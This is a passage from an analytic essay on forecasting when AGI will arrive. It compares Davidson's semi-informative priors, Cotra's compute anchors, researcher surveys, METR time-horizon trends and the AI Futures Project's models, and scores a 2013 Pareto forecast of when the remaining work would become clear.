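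In Open Philanthropy's report, Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as several independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. This makes early success much less likely and later success more likely. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chance of AGI was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

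The models agree only because the forecaster in them doesn't know how many parts are left. If a forecaster knew in 2020 that two independent parts had each resisted 64 years of effort, the 20% from Laplace's rule would drop to 4%, and with three such parts to 0.8%. Assuming identical trials is therefore a tolerable simplification only for a forecaster who can't tell how much work remains.

### The academic reviews

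Three sets of academic comments accompanied the report. The economist Robin Hanson began his, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered throughout the text. The complaint applies to the 8% figure, which depends on choices about growth rates, start dates and weights that are easy to miss in a summary.

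Another reviewer thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other single number, but doubted that a single number was the right goal, because merging several distributions into one hides how little confidence anyone has in them. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although a cautious person might treat them differently. The reviewer preferred to keep the distributions separate and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret.

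Davidson illustrated the difference with a choice about funding AI safety research. Funding it is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not funding it is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible distributions, one implies that AGI is near and four imply that it is far off. The average value of funding is 3/5, less than the 1 from not funding, so a planner who maximises expected value would not fund the research. But the worst regret is 1 from funding and 2 from not funding, so a planner who minimises the worst regret would fund it.

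This is relevant to Fallenstein and Mennen's case for short-term strategies. A planner who minimises regret could favour such strategies even with a much lower probability of AGI arriving early, if being unprepared would be bad enough.

### What the objections mean for the time to taxi

Davidson's objection to scale invariance also applies to taxiing, but less strongly. Working out how far away a goal is should usually be easier than reaching it, and taxiing can't begin later than AGI. Someone who gave AGI a 1/300 chance in the first year must therefore give taxiing at least that much. It is hard to say how much more, because Davidson collected data on when people finished technologies, not on when they could first tell how much work was left.

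The table applies Davidson's framework to the time to taxi as seen from 2013, with yearly trials starting in 1956 and α = 1. The figures are illustrative and don't come from Davidson or the 2013 paper.

| First-trial probability for taxiing | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 15% | 34% | 58 years |
| 1/10 | 13% | 31% | 66 years |
| 1/50 | 9% | 22% | 106 years |
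| 1/100 | 6% | 16% | 156 years |
| 1/300 | 3% | 8% | 356 years |

A first-trial probability of 1/10 hardly changes the Pareto forecast, but one of 1/100 halves the 30-year figure. Fallenstein and Mennen's curve is therefore a good approximation only for someone who would have expected taxiing to begin within a few decades of 1956. Still, the yearly chance in every row is highest at the start and then slowly falls, so accepting the objection lowers the near-term probabilities without restoring the shape of a normal curve.

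Some of the other criticisms mostly don't apply to a forecast of when taxiing will begin. Davidson had to rule out the next few years by hand because AGI was visibly not close, whereas taxiing could begin without such warning. The models with several parts matched his simple one only while nobody knew how many parts were left, and nobody knows that before taxiing begins.

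## Methods based on measurement, and whether the distance to AGI is now clear

The forecasts so far rest mainly on how much time or effort has already gone into AI. Another approach is to measure how far AI has come and how fast it is improving, then calculate when it will reach AGI. This requires a quantity to track, its rate of change, and the value it has to reach. Fermi's team had a target value for their reactor, but in 2013 nobody had one for AGI. A method that reliably measured the remaining distance would therefore be a sign that taxiing had begun.

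### Compute anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential attempt of the early 2020s. In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", she estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train an AI that would transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, describes the method as simple division once a forecaster knows how much computation AGI needs and how quickly developers are getting more. GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time of Cotra's report, had taken about 10^23 operations to train.

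Cotra used biology to estimate the computation required. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Her highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. She gave probabilities to these and several anchors in between, and got a median of around 2050. The anchors are so far apart that crossing the range would take 36 years even if the available computing power tripled every year, so her careful weighting of them still left the distance uncertain.

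The reviewer thought Cotra's premises had held up impressively but that the date she predicted was about twenty years too late. Much of the error came from her estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. She assumed this requirement would halve every two or three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that it halves about every eight months for language models. Over a decade, the requirement falls by a factor of 16 if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it halves every eight months.

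But AGI has not arrived, so "twenty years too late" only compares Cotra's forecast with newer ones. The same review, as read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), describes the current debate as being over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If the later dates are right, Cotra's forecast will look much better than it does now.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys measure opinion rather than distance, but they can still help show whether taxiing has begun. If researchers knew how much work was left, they should give similar dates for AGI, and those dates shouldn't change much between surveys.

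In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in the largest survey of its kind at the time. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. That date had barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. The survey also asked about the full automation of every occupation, and those answers gave 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The two questions sound nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between their answers suggests that the researchers had no clear idea of the distance to AGI.

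On the forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can submit a probability, the median date for the first general AI system fell from the 2050s in early 2022 to the early 2030s by early 2025. The question defines a general system as one that passes a fixed set of tests, including assembling a model car, so these forecasts are not quite about AGI either.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months. This comparison covers short-term progress, and a forecaster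 can be right about next year's models without knowing how many more years AGI will take.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the most widely used measure of progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. According to a summary on emptysqua.re, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may take only minutes.

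GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months over that period. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

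Forecasts based on this trend have done fairly well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, described her January forecast for the end of the year. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

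Individual horizons are very uncertain. The 95% interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In METR's January version of the test, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

The trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, including people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, even that error would shift forecast dates by only about four months.

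The same arithmetic makes the distance to AGI look almost measurable. If AGI required a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, getting there from 27 hours would take about 22 months at the current pace. A horizon of ten working years would take only another 12 months. Forecasters could therefore disagree greatly about the required horizon and still agree roughly on the date.

But this assumes that equal multiples of time are equal amounts of progress, and they may not be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are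 tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, which is reassuring about recent models but is little evidence about tasks that take months.

Extrapolating METR's time horizons also depends on test tasks resembling real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 18 months at the current doubling time. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the trend in test scores can't be used to forecast when AI will reach a given horizon on real work.

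### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. It built a model to predict dates from such trends. An early version forecast when AI would reach a milestone called the *Automated Coder*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model used METR's horizons to estimate how much *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, it would take to reach that point.

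One of its 33 parameters sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, but if every doubling takes the same time, it never does. Both curves fit a short run of data quite well, so it's hard to tell from the existing measurements which is right.

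Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) recognised the problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing in August that it was unclear what time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They also estimated the finishing value in two other ways, from AI companies' revenue and from *coding uplift* (how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers), but their forecasts hardly changed.

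Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. METR's evaluators examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside and estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that it was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

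In this latest version, all the forecasters expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as AGI, and in January Eli Lifland's median for it was still 2035.

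Simpler methods give the new forecast some support. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures, including the quality of AI's research judgement, the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI does, and the uplift that employees report. Nearly all these methods give an arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The dates agree closely, but the methods share much of their evidence, which comes largely from one company. The group's forecasting record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to about 75%. But by the November estimate of AI's contribution to research, reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

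### The case that taxiing has begun

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post called *Reflections*, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", by which he meant AGI as OpenAI had traditionally understood it. If he was right, at least one laboratory knew by then how to build AGI, though not necessarily how far away it was. Altman also has an interest in sounding confident, because his company raises money to build AGI.

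Later events are better evidence. AI has improved along fairly regular trends for years, and Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasised that the evaluators in the Anthropic assessment had also seen no bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further. Several well-known forecasters then shortened their timelines. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

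Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between insights and grind, and their example of a problem that needs an insight is the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. If companies can now get insights by using more computation, the missing insights for AGI may have become a matter of grind, and so easier to forecast.

### The case that it has not

Mathematics is also a field where a computer can check the answer, and that may not be true of much of the work that remains. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

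METR found a similar weakness in its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, which would leave forecasters without a rate of progress from which to calculate an arrival date.

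Narayanan also doubts that automating tasks will automate research as a whole. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, leaving humans with the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and have become only moderately faster. His view is a reasonable default, though he accepts that some of the current limits on AI researchers could disappear soon.

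Experts' forecasts also still differ by decades, and some of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. People use several different things as stand-ins for it: an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher, a machine that outperforms workers at every task, and a system that passes Metaculus's tests. Even the evidence behind the November forecasts is hard for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

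The strongest evidence against taxiing may be how far the forecasts moved. If people know how far away something is, a single report shouldn't make them expect it several years sooner. A team counting layers of uranium bricks doesn't discover in November that it needs half as many as it thought in August. Taxiing probably hasn't begun if it requires the field as a whole to know how much work is left. But if a clear path is enough, a growing part of the field thinks it has one, and those people could be right.

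### Scoring the 2013 model

With a 1956 start date, the wait had lasted 57 years when the paper came out and has now lasted 70. Under the Pareto model with α = 1, the chance that taxiing would begin by 2026 was therefore 1 − 57/70, or about 19%. The table compares this with the chances under the smaller exponent and under two normal curves for the further wait, both with a median of 57 years.

| Model in 2013 | Taxiing begins by 2026 | It doesn't |
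|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 19% | 81% |
| Pareto, α = 1/2 | 10% | 90% |
| Normal, standard deviation 20 years | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Normal, standard deviation 40 years | 14% | 86% |

If taxiing has begun, the Pareto model beats the narrower normal curve by about 13 to 1 with α = 1 and about 7 to 1 with α = 1/2. If it has not, the normal curve beats the Pareto model with α = 1, but only by about 1.2 to 1.

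The 13 to 1 advantage comes partly from using a narrow curve for comparison. Against the wider normal curve, it shrinks to about 1.4 to 1, although 8% of that curve's probability lies before 2013.

The result is weaker still because nobody knows for certain which row of events to score. Suppose everything people have seen since 2013 is ten times as likely if taxiing has begun as if it hasn't. The evidence then favours the Pareto model with α = 1 over the narrow normal curve by only about 2.4 to 1. But the conclusion still depends heavily on the starting curve. After the same evidence, someone who began with the Pareto model would be about 70% sure that taxiing had begun, and someone who began with the normal curve only about 12% sure.

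Counting research effort instead of years would change the result again. If total research since 1956 has grown by 11% a year, the rate at which AI papers were increasing when Davidson wrote, it has almost quadrupled since 2013. With α = 1, the chance that taxiing would begin by 2026 then rises to 74%. If it has not begun, that would be a real failure for this forecast and would favour the narrow normal curve by nearly 4 to 1.

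If taxiing has not begun, the original version with α = 1 now gives a 12.5% chance that it will begin in the next ten years, and a median further wait of 70 years, to 2096. Hardly anyone should adopt those numbers today, because they leave out the time horizons, the proofs, the acceleration at Anthropic and the failures on open-ended research. People still disagree about what this evidence implies, but that is no longer a good reason to ignore it completely.

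The outcome also cannot show whether the model is well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 19% chance happen about 19% of the time, so calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. It would take roughly 80 independent cases to distinguish a true rate of 19% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence, and AGI is only one. Researchers could apply the same formula to other ambitious technologies, but they would need to know when people first had a clear idea of how much work was left on each, and histories of technology seldom record that date.
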